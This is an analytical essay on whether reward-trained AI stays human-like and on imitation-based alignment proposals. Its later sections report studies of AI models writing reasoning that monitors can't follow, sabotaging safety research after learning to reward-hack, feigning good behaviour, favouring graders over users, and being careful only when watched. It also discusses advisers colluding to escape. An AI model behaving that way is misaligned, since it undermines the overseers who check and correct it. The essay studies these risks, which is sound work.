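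The systems' search as a whole is more clearly unlike a person's, though each step may be human-typical. Anthropic describes how a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands. It did not settle the hypothesis, but it found a new bound on the Riemann zeta function. People also guess, fail and try again, but nobody tries 650 ideas in one sitting and then works as 60 copies. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed.

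### Better judgement than the experts

Outside mathematics, much of the skill in research is choosing which experiment to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal*, with eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Each participant, human or AI, designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, which separated judgement from programming skill.

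Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

That measures how good the choices were, not how human they were. Suppose an expert needs ten experiments to learn what Opus learns from four. Her ten might include the same four plus six that happened not to help, or she might never have thought of those four. In the first case, Opus would be choosing much as she does but with fewer wasted experiments, like the chess models that removed their demonstrators' blunders. In the second, it would be departing from how she does research. To tell the two apart, someone would have to estimate how likely the experts were to make each of Opus's choices.

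### Does reward training create abilities?

If reward training only makes a base model's existing abilities more reliable, then the discoveries of 2026 were in some sense already available to an imitator. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts does is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

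Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, while a reward-trained version solves A in 90% and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained version has an average success rate of 45% and the base model 5.5%. With 500 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, and the trained version still solves only A.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Reward-trained models did better than their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when both had few attempts at each problem, but worse when both had many. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts. The trained models' solutions were also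 ones that the base models were already fairly likely to produce. By contrast, a model could learn to solve new problems by training to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning.

One objection is that a weak model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked attempts at some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also right, and on that measure reward training did extend what models could do.

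Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters more than 2,000 steps of reward training on 136,000 problems, including many logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, the range of solvable problems shrank, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

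The starting model in that experiment had learned from the outputs of a reward-trained model, so it wasn't a pure imitator of people. Liu and colleagues also kept replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent version of the model being trained, so the penalty limited how fast the model moved away from its starting point but not how far it eventually went.

Later experiments suggest when each side is right. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), a model first learned invented operations on strings of letters. Reward training on problems that combined two operations then taught it to combine more than two, which it had never practised. Training it to copy correct solutions to the same problems did not teach it to do this. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial tasks whose components the researchers controlled.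 Reward training extended the model's abilities only on problems just beyond what it could already do, and only if the first stage of training had included at least a little relevant material.

The distinction between creating an ability and making it more likely also matters less over a long task. Suppose a proof needs 50 correct choices in a row. A base model that makes the right choice half the time completes the proof about once in 10^15 attempts. If reward training raises the chance at each step to 95%, the model succeeds 7.7% of the time. No single step is new, since the base model already took each one half the time, but only the trained model can complete the proof in a practical number of attempts. The trained model's divergence from the base model is about 25 nats over the whole proof.

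This is why the discoveries of reward-trained systems don't show what a pure imitator could do. Their base models might find the same proofs in a thousand attempts, or might never find them in practice. Running the base models on the same 4,000 problems and counting the attempts would help to show which is true.

### Predicting what people choose

Using the earlier definition of an imitator, we can measure human-likeness directly by how much probability a model gives to what people did. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur to do well on this measure. They collected more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, wrote each experiment out as text, and trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices.

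Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per choice on people whose data it wasn't trained on. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and psychologists' models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment, averaged 0.56. Llama's loss was 0.14 nats per choice higher than Centaur's, so Llama must diverge from people by at least that much. At that rate, 100 choices would typically let an observer tell Llama from a person at odds of over a million to one. Ordinary text had therefore left out a good deal about how people choose, and records of their choices supplied some of it.

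Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks that weren't in its training data. One changed the story of a familiar experiment from spaceships to flying carpets, another had people choose between three slot machines instead of two, and a third tested logical reasoning. Centaur predicted people's behavior better than Llama did in all three. When Centaur made its own choices instead of predicting someone else's, it produced a spread of strategies similar to people's.

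Critics tested Centaur in situations less like the human choices it was trained on. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) tested its short-term memory. People can repeat about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for some experiments with an order to choose one particular option. Centaur often still predicted what the original participants had chosen. It seems to have relied on patterns in their earlier choices, much like the imitation-trained driving systems that repeat the last recorded action.

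Centaur's training data contained no participants with that order, and no one had trained it to forget digits. But these failures matter for safety, because a model can fit people closely across 160 experiments and still have a superhuman memory that the experiments didn't reveal. Centaur's scores also cover only single choices in short laboratory tasks, not how it would conduct a month of research.

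Centaur learned from human choices alone, whereas reward training tends to make models less like people. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that models trained on rewards gave much less varied answers than those trained only on examples. Different people give different answers, so a model that loses this variety can become less human-like even if each of its answers is one a person might write.

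### Do better models read less like people?

People read unexpected words more slowly. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, which is also the score that language models are trained to minimize. If a model's surprisals rise and fall with people's reading times, its expectations resemble theirs.

Among small language models, those that predicted text better also better predicted how long people spent reading each word. Oh and Schuler (2023) found the reverse among larger models from several families in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* The large models were trained on so much text that they predicted even rare names well, while people still slowed down at them. In another paper, Oh and Schuler reported that the match with reading times peaked after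 training on about two billion words or parts of words, a tiny fraction of what leading models are trained on.

This supports Yudkowsky's point that predicting people is different from resembling them. Training rewards a model for predicting what the writer will say next, and a model that does this better than any reader is a better imitator of writers. A poor match with reading times is therefore a sign that the model has more knowledge to draw on than a person has, not that imitation has failed.

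Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin found in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* that training models to follow instructions often made them worse at predicting reading times than their base versions. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi and colleagues found that predictions taken from large models' earlier layers, before the network had finished processing, matched people as well as small models did, or better. A large model may therefore form something like a reader's expectations before its later layers improve on them, so whether its output is human-typical depends on what those layers add.

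### Reasoning that people can't follow

When reward training scores only the answer, nothing in it keeps a model's chain of thought readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an early demonstration, in which DeepSeek gave a base model reward training without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages. The company then added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

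Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Most of the reward-trained ones wrote passages that people and AI monitors couldn't follow, then returned to clear prose for the answer. Claude models were the exception. These passages were more common on harder questions. When Jose made one model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, so at least some of the unreadable text was useful. But when the same model attempted a question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were no more accurate than the others.

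A second group, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), found a private vocabulary in OpenAI's o3. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they quote reasoning that uses words such as "watchers", "disclaim" and "overshadow" in senses an ordinary reader would not recognise.

Illegible text is about the clearest evidence that a model has left the human distribution, because a base model would give those passages very little probability. Readable reasoning is weaker evidence that a model has stayed within it, since the reasoning may leave out what determined the answer, as people's explanations do. This also affects how mathematicians learn from the new proofs. OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together* gives a readable account of how its models found them, but another model wrote that account after reading the original chains of thought. It may make the process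 seem tidier than it was, as a person might when explaining a decision long afterwards.

### Whom does the model try to please?

None of these measures covers what a model is trying to achieve, which matters most for safety. A model that aims to help its users and one that aims for high marks will usually do the same thing, because graders mostly reward helpful work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to distinguish these aims. The researchers used versions of o3 from different stages of a single run of reward training, without any safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose.

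Later versions of the model sided with the grader more often. The versions came from the same training run, so a difference in the starting model can't explain the change. This is some of the best evidence that reward training moves a model away from the decent person its developers had in mind. However, nobody would release the model in that form, and the researchers themselves gave it the beliefs. Safety training might reverse the trend or merely hide it.

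It also isn't clear that siding with a grader is unlike human behavior. Students who learn that an examiner likes a certain style will write in it, whatever their teacher prefers, and a faithful imitator of students would do the same. But an imitator of people shouldn't side with the grader more and more as training goes on, across tasks in which most people would put the user first. Measuring this would require giving people the same conflicts and comparing how often they and the AI systems side with the grader.

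### The case that models keep a human character

Marks and colleagues offer an account of AI assistants in which more human-like behaviour survives training. They propose that a model learns to portray many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If so, a reward-trained model behaves like a person because it is still portraying one, and developers can predict how it will generalise by asking what sort of person would do what it was trained to do.

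An experiment by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fits this account well. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the requests explained that it was for a class. A person who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, unlike one who supplies them for a lesson. If the model had only learned to write bad code, the purpose given in the requests shouldn't have affected its other answers.

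Reward training can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. As it did, it also began to sabotage safety research and feign good behaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference apparently came from the kind of character the model learned to play.

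This counts against the idea that reward training simply replaces a human-like character with a reward-maximiser. It is harder to reconcile with the unreadable reasoning, since no character in the training text thinks like that, and it provides little evidence about a search that runs to millions of tokens. A recognisable character may still be untrustworthy. The saboteur in Anthropic's experiment was human-like, and whether it appeared depended on a single sentence in the instructions.

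## Can human-like steps be combined into research beyond any one person?

The biochemist relies on a statistician to check her analysis, a colleague to explain the pump, and thousands of papers that she could never have written. An AI might likewise outdo any one person by organising many steps that are each close to what a person would do. Several proposals since 2018 try to get new ability this way or by giving people better help. All of them go beyond recorded human behaviour at some point, and critics doubt that the AI will still behave well when that happens.

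### Dividing one question among many copies

Christiano had suggested that people could demonstrate tasks with help from earlier AIs, so that each new imitator copies a person and an AI working together. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a training procedure called iterated amplification.

Suppose the biochemist has one day to explain why her enzyme stops working after an hour at 40 °C. She sends sub-questions to several copies of the current model. One copy checks whether the enzyme would unfold at that temperature, another whether a contaminant could be breaking it down, and a third whether cooling should restore the enzyme's activity. She reads their answers and writes a conclusion. The model is then trained to predict her conclusion from the original question alone. In the next round she uses copies of the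 improved model, which can directly answer questions that used to take her and the earlier copies a day.

The model's first answers are random, so at the start she is effectively working alone. It learns to copy the simple answers she can give unaided, then helps her give slightly better ones, which it learns to copy in turn. To save her time, a second model learns how she chooses sub-questions and combines the answers, then does this in her place. If she asks five sub-questions each time and everything works perfectly, six levels of help give the model the abilities of 19,531 people who each worked for a day. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the limit of this process as a massive tree of people consulting each other. Reaching that limit exactly would take infinite data and an infinitely large model.

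Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five puzzles with known answers. In one, the model gets a table that sends each of 64 numbers to another, and has to find where a number ends up after as many as 64 moves. This question is easy to split into two: where the first 32 moves lead, and where another 32 lead from there. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly with amplification as with ordinary training on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Amplification required tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split interesting real problems.

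Once the model begins to copy the larger organisation, it is no longer imitating recorded behaviour, because nobody has recorded 19,531 people cooperating on one enzyme. The finished model also doesn't keep the organisation's structure, since it learns only which answer goes with which question. Christiano and colleagues expect it to generally reach the answer in a different way, perhaps with shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. These shortcuts can make the model much more efficient, but they also mean that its steps may not be typical of humans, even if the steps in the training data are.

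In Hubinger's version, a person and the previous model therefore inspect the new model at intervals for signs of deception. These inspectors are at least as capable as the system the new model is copying. But if the new model finds a more compact way to do the same work, it could become more capable than its inspectors.

Amplification also can't do research that people are unable to divide up. Hubinger notes that it would fall short if hard problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. The biochemist might be able to explain her enzyme only after thinking about the whole problem for months, and it isn't obvious that any number of people working for one day each could do the same.

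### Good people in a system nobody understands

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) argues that this is also a safety problem. He draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written instructions that let the whole system converse in it. Such a person couldn't make the system's restaurant order reflect her own taste in food. Similarly, he argues, good people who each handle one small step can't make a system good if none of them understands what it is doing. He calls such a system a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

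His test case is a group of people who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no obvious everyday metaphor. They might pass notes that add up to a program much smarter than they are, but then they couldn't tell whether it was using its knowledge for good or evil.

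Christiano replied that bad goals come from particular kinds of optimisation, so he wants to combine safe agents in ways that add ability without adding those kinds of optimisation. He agreed that good agents could still carry out a harmful search together, in which case the scheme would fail. He thought the dispute was about how far thinking can be divided up, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

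Yudkowsky's example depends heavily on the one-day limit, since he accepted that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. The limit exists because training needs many examples, and developers couldn't collect enough if each took a month. Relaxing it would also require an imitator that can copy a month of learning, which Byrnes doubts is possible.

### How quickly small departures add up

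Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as safe as that person. He objected that real imitations are inexact, and that amplification combines them into groups and then builds imitations of those groups.

He thought the kind of error mattered more than its size. A copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would be nearly as trustworthy as Christiano himself. But if the only guarantee is that people can't tell the copy from Christiano, it could do any harm that people can't detect. For example, it might write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. It is easy to test that the program solves the cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else.

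Yudkowsky imagined an assembly that sends a quadrillion messages, in which a dishonest predictor could corrupt about a billion by moving only a millionth of its probability onto false messages. This adds about 10^-6 nats of error per message, the same error as the very accurate imitator in the earlier safety calculation. Each check against a real person therefore provides almost no evidence of the dishonesty. A million samples would favor an honest predictor over the dishonest one by a factor of only e, or about 2.7. Reaching 1,000 to 1 would take about seven million samples, or about 19,000 years of work if each sample is one person's day.

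Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of samples would expose each bad predictor. But he agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and that his approach couldn't rely on it. He wanted a more capable overseer to look inside each model, and he wanted methods for finding situations where the model would behave badly. He said that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. Christiano's version of amplification therefore gets much of its safety from inspection rather than imitation.

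They also disagreed about how much repair work the scheme would need. Yudkowsky expected that a stack of AIs training other AIs would fail repeatedly, with too little time to fix it. Christiano compared the scheme to an encryption library, which takes effort to get working but can then use longer keys without new research. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment is that kind of problem.

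A few years later, after GPT-3 came out, Christiano argued that progress in language models had made Yudkowsky's view look much worse. Yudkowsky had called it "a pretty huge ask" for an imitation to preserve a person's intelligence and goodness, even inside a strange bureaucracy. Christiano now expected inexact imitations to do useful work and to share most of people's common-sense judgements about what they ought to do. He thought this would quite plausibly happen well before any AI imitated people only as a means to some other goal. He also thought these qualities would probably survive when many models worked together, though he said this wasn't clear.

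Christiano was responding to a MIRI researcher who had said that getting a model to give good answers to simple ethical questions was never the hard part, and he partly agreed. The researcher replied that Yudkowsky's view didn't look much worse to him yet. He still doubted that the most difficult thinking, such as finding new insights into certain mathematical problems, could be split among harmless reasoners without making the whole dangerous. Another participant added that a good imitator of people would copy their hypocrisy, such as saying that lying is wrong and then lying.

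I think Christiano was right about individual models, which now do a lot of useful work and usually know what people would want. There is less evidence about assemblies. The 60 or so copies of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis cooperated well enough to find a new bound, but they had been through reward training. A model's good character can also be fragile. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to damage GPT-4o's. If an assembly consists of copies of one model, they might all go wrong together.

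### Copying the reasons as well as the moves

Cognitive Emulation, which the AI company Conjecture proposed in 2023, tries to make AI reach answers the way humans do, whereas amplification lets the finished model find its own way. According to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, a successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Its builders would limit its abilities and make it reason in ways that people can understand and control.

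An imitator trained on records of chess games might play like a person but choose its moves in a way no player would recognise. A cognitive emulation would reach each move by steps a player could follow. If it did the biochemist's research, she could have made each inference herself, and a discovery would have to come from combining many of them.

The main difficulty is that most records show what people decided but not why. The system's builders would have to supply their own account of how people think, which would go beyond what the records show. They could use language models for the individual steps, but then the reasoning inside each step would be hard to see. If a step is small enough, people may be able to check its result without seeing the reasoning. This is convincing for arithmetic, but less so for a judgement such as which temperature to try next.

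The proposal is still closer to an outline than to a tested method. By the end of 2024, Conjecture was describing its approach as cognitive software, built from AI components that people can inspect. There seems to be no public example of such a system making a scientific discovery.

### Asking for research from a world that never happened

A model that has learned to predict documents can predict ones that nobody has written. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using this to get research that people would have done in other circumstances. A developer might give the model evidence that a talented group started a project, then ask for the paper the group published a year later. To predict the paper, the model has to work out what the group would have learned during that year.

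The context given in a prompt makes a big difference to the model's response. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it replied that there was no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it at least appeared to attempt one. They point out that a document presented as a solution may not contain the model's best attempt.

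The new ideas should come from people in the imagined world, but the model may instead treat the document as written by an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from people in 1990 but almost certainly from a computer in 2022. Similarly, asking for research that people are unlikely to produce makes an AI author more plausible. If the model treats a hostile superintelligence as the most likely author, it will try to imitate what that AI would write. This could be dangerous even if the model is much less capable than the AI it is imitating.

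Suppose the model thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that such an AI already exists and would fake whatever evidence the developer provides. If people have one chance in 100 of producing the requested paper, the odds are about 100 to 1 that people wrote it. If they have one chance in a million, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the AI wrote it.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest describing worlds in which advanced AI is less likely. For example, a nuclear war might set civilisation back but leave enough AI safety researchers alive to keep working for a long time. Other options include a disaster that destroys chip factories or a sharp rise in the price of computing power. But no description of the future can remove the chance that a hostile AI already exists and is faking the evidence. The described events also have to be plausible given what the model has learned, because an unlikely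 war would itself be evidence of an AI.

This limit conflicts with amplification. If developers feed one year's predicted research back into the model as the starting point for the next, they are describing a world where a year of research appeared overnight. If each request has a 1% chance of being met by people, the chance that people meet three in a row is one in a million, and in the example above an AI becomes the more likely author. Training on the outputs is also risky, because the model learns that AIs write this kind of text. Hubinger and colleagues prefer to run separate requests in parallel, but if each has an independent 1% chance of an AI author, developers should expect about one AI-written output per 100 requests.

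Hubinger and colleagues accepted that the method won't work for abilities beyond any conceivable human society, because the model would almost certainly predict an AI's work instead of a human's. They considered it the safest approach known at the time for abilities up to slightly superhuman. It works best if hostile AI is unlikely anyway, which is when people need it least. It also assumes that the model is a predictor, and they were unsure whether that holds after reward training.

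### A person with a slightly smarter adviser

In 2025 Cole Wyeth proposed adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, in which a person gains new ability from an AI adviser. The helpers in amplification are copies of an AI that learned from the person, but this adviser is a separate AI that developers train by other means and keep only slightly smarter than the person. A strict protocol determines which advice she can safely use. Developers record what she does with this help and train an imitator on the recordings. The imitator then gets a slightly smarter adviser of its own.

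Wyeth illustrates the protocol with a bet. The biochemist can take $6, or have someone pick one of ten hard calculations at random and pay her $10 if the answer is yes. She can check an answer easily but can't find one herself. If the adviser shows her that seven of the answers are yes, the bet is worth at least $7 and she should take it. If it shows her only five, the bet may be worth as little as $5. She might expect half of the others to be yes too, which would make the bet worth $7.50, but the adviser may have hidden the ones that are no, so she should take the $6. But if she knows that the other five calculations are too hard for the adviser, its silence about them isn't evidence that the answers are no, and she can safely bet.

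The second case depends on knowing what the adviser can't do. Wyeth later doubted the plan for a related reason. A language model can store the results of an enormous amount of calculation during pre-training, so it is very hard to set a limit on what it can work out afterwards.

Byrnes objected that the advisers might all want to escape and work together to manipulate the person. Wyeth thought they were unlikely to share a goal, because they would come from separate training runs. The protocol would also tightly limit what early advisers could do. The person would ask for a proof of a particular statement, a program would check the proof, and she would learn only whether the adviser had succeeded. This is much safer than reading an essay by a smarter AI, but few questions about enzymes can be put in that form. Wyeth hoped to extend the protocol to less rigorous arguments, and put the chance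 of catastrophic failure at around 25% even if everything was done right.

Their dispute about continual learning matters here too. If Byrnes is right that an imitator can't keep learning as a person does, the first round of copying would lose more than the adviser had added.

Wyeth also argues briefly that imitation is the easiest route to alignment. An AI aligned with someone has to understand her values in detail and also pursue them, and getting it to pursue them is surprisingly hard. A faithful imitator doesn't need this as a separate step, because by acting as she would, it pursues her values as she does.

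The argument works if the imitation is faithful, and Wyeth agrees that it must stay faithful in new circumstances and over long periods. The hard problem is then making the model generalise, which Wyeth considers difficult but more like ordinary engineering and theory. This seems a real advantage, because developers can measure some failures to generalise before they matter. However, they can't measure failures in circumstances they can't create, which include most of the dangerous ones.

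A later plan, Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), drops the adviser and aims to learn an emulation of one person. Wyeth tries to answer Yudkowsky's point that an actress who predicts someone perfectly may have to be smarter than that person. He argues that if someone's choices followed with certainty from what the model could see, predicting those choices would be no harder than simulating the person. The developers would therefore give the model recordings of the person's brain and body, making them gradually more out of date during training so that the model couldn't just read off a choice the person had already made. They would also start with an untrained model, so that a failure would be unlikely to produce something much smarter than the person.

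Wyeth thinks the outside world is the biggest obstacle. If the model has to predict anything besides the person it imitates, such as what a visitor will say next, it needs abilities that person doesn't have. The recordings would therefore have to come from a very carefully controlled environment.

A successful emulation could do new research by running faster or longer than a person. A critic replied that a rival willing to abandon human ways of thinking would build something smarter. Wyeth agrees that pure imitation almost certainly uses computing power less efficiently than current methods. Wyeth hopes that people will pause those methods or that emulations will learn to improve themselves safely.

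### Staying careful where nobody can check

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) argues that people who can't do a piece of research may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible one, so an AI trained on their approval might repeat their mistakes. The essay suggests training AI on work that people can judge, until it weighs evidence and reports its findings as well as the best human experts do. Developers would then rely on these habits carrying over to work that people can't judge.

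The AI would copy the experts' standards without having to share their conclusions, so it could discover that those conclusions were wrong. This proposal is less purely imitative than the others, because people's judgements can also serve as rewards.

| Proposal | What it imitates | Where novelty enters | What must generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | A person helped by earlier versions of the model | Many short pieces of work put together | Good behaviour, from one copy to a large assembly |
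| Cognitive Emulation | The steps of human reasoning | Long chains of steps that people can follow | The builders' account of how people think |
| Conditioning a predictor | Researchers in an imagined world | The circumstances of that world | The prediction that people, not AIs, wrote the research |
| Robust augmentation and distillation | A person who uses filtered advice | The smarter adviser | The person's judgement, as advisers get smarter |
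| Training on judgeable research | Experts' standards of evidence and honesty | The AI's own investigations | Care and honesty, where nobody can judge the work |

The hope behind the last proposal is reasonable, since scientists learn this way too. The biochemist practised on experiments with known results and kept her standards when she moved on to unknown ones. But she also had colleagues who might repeat her work, and she cared whether the enzyme behaved as she said. An AI might instead learn to be careful only when someone can catch its mistakes, and it would get the same marks in training as one that was always careful.

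Developers can test whether an AI reports carefully and honestly by asking questions that seem impossible to judge but whose answers they secretly know, such as the results of unpublished experiments. An AI that reported carelessly or dishonestly on 1% of such questions would have only about a 5% chance of answering 300 without a failure. A clean record on 300 is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1% on questions of that kind. It is much weaker evidence about questions whose answers nobody knows, particularly if the AI can tell the two kinds of question apart.

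In the experiment with o3, later versions sided more often with the grader, which gives some reason to worry. An AI with that habit would work carefully as long as its graders could recognise careful work, and might stop doing so where they couldn't.
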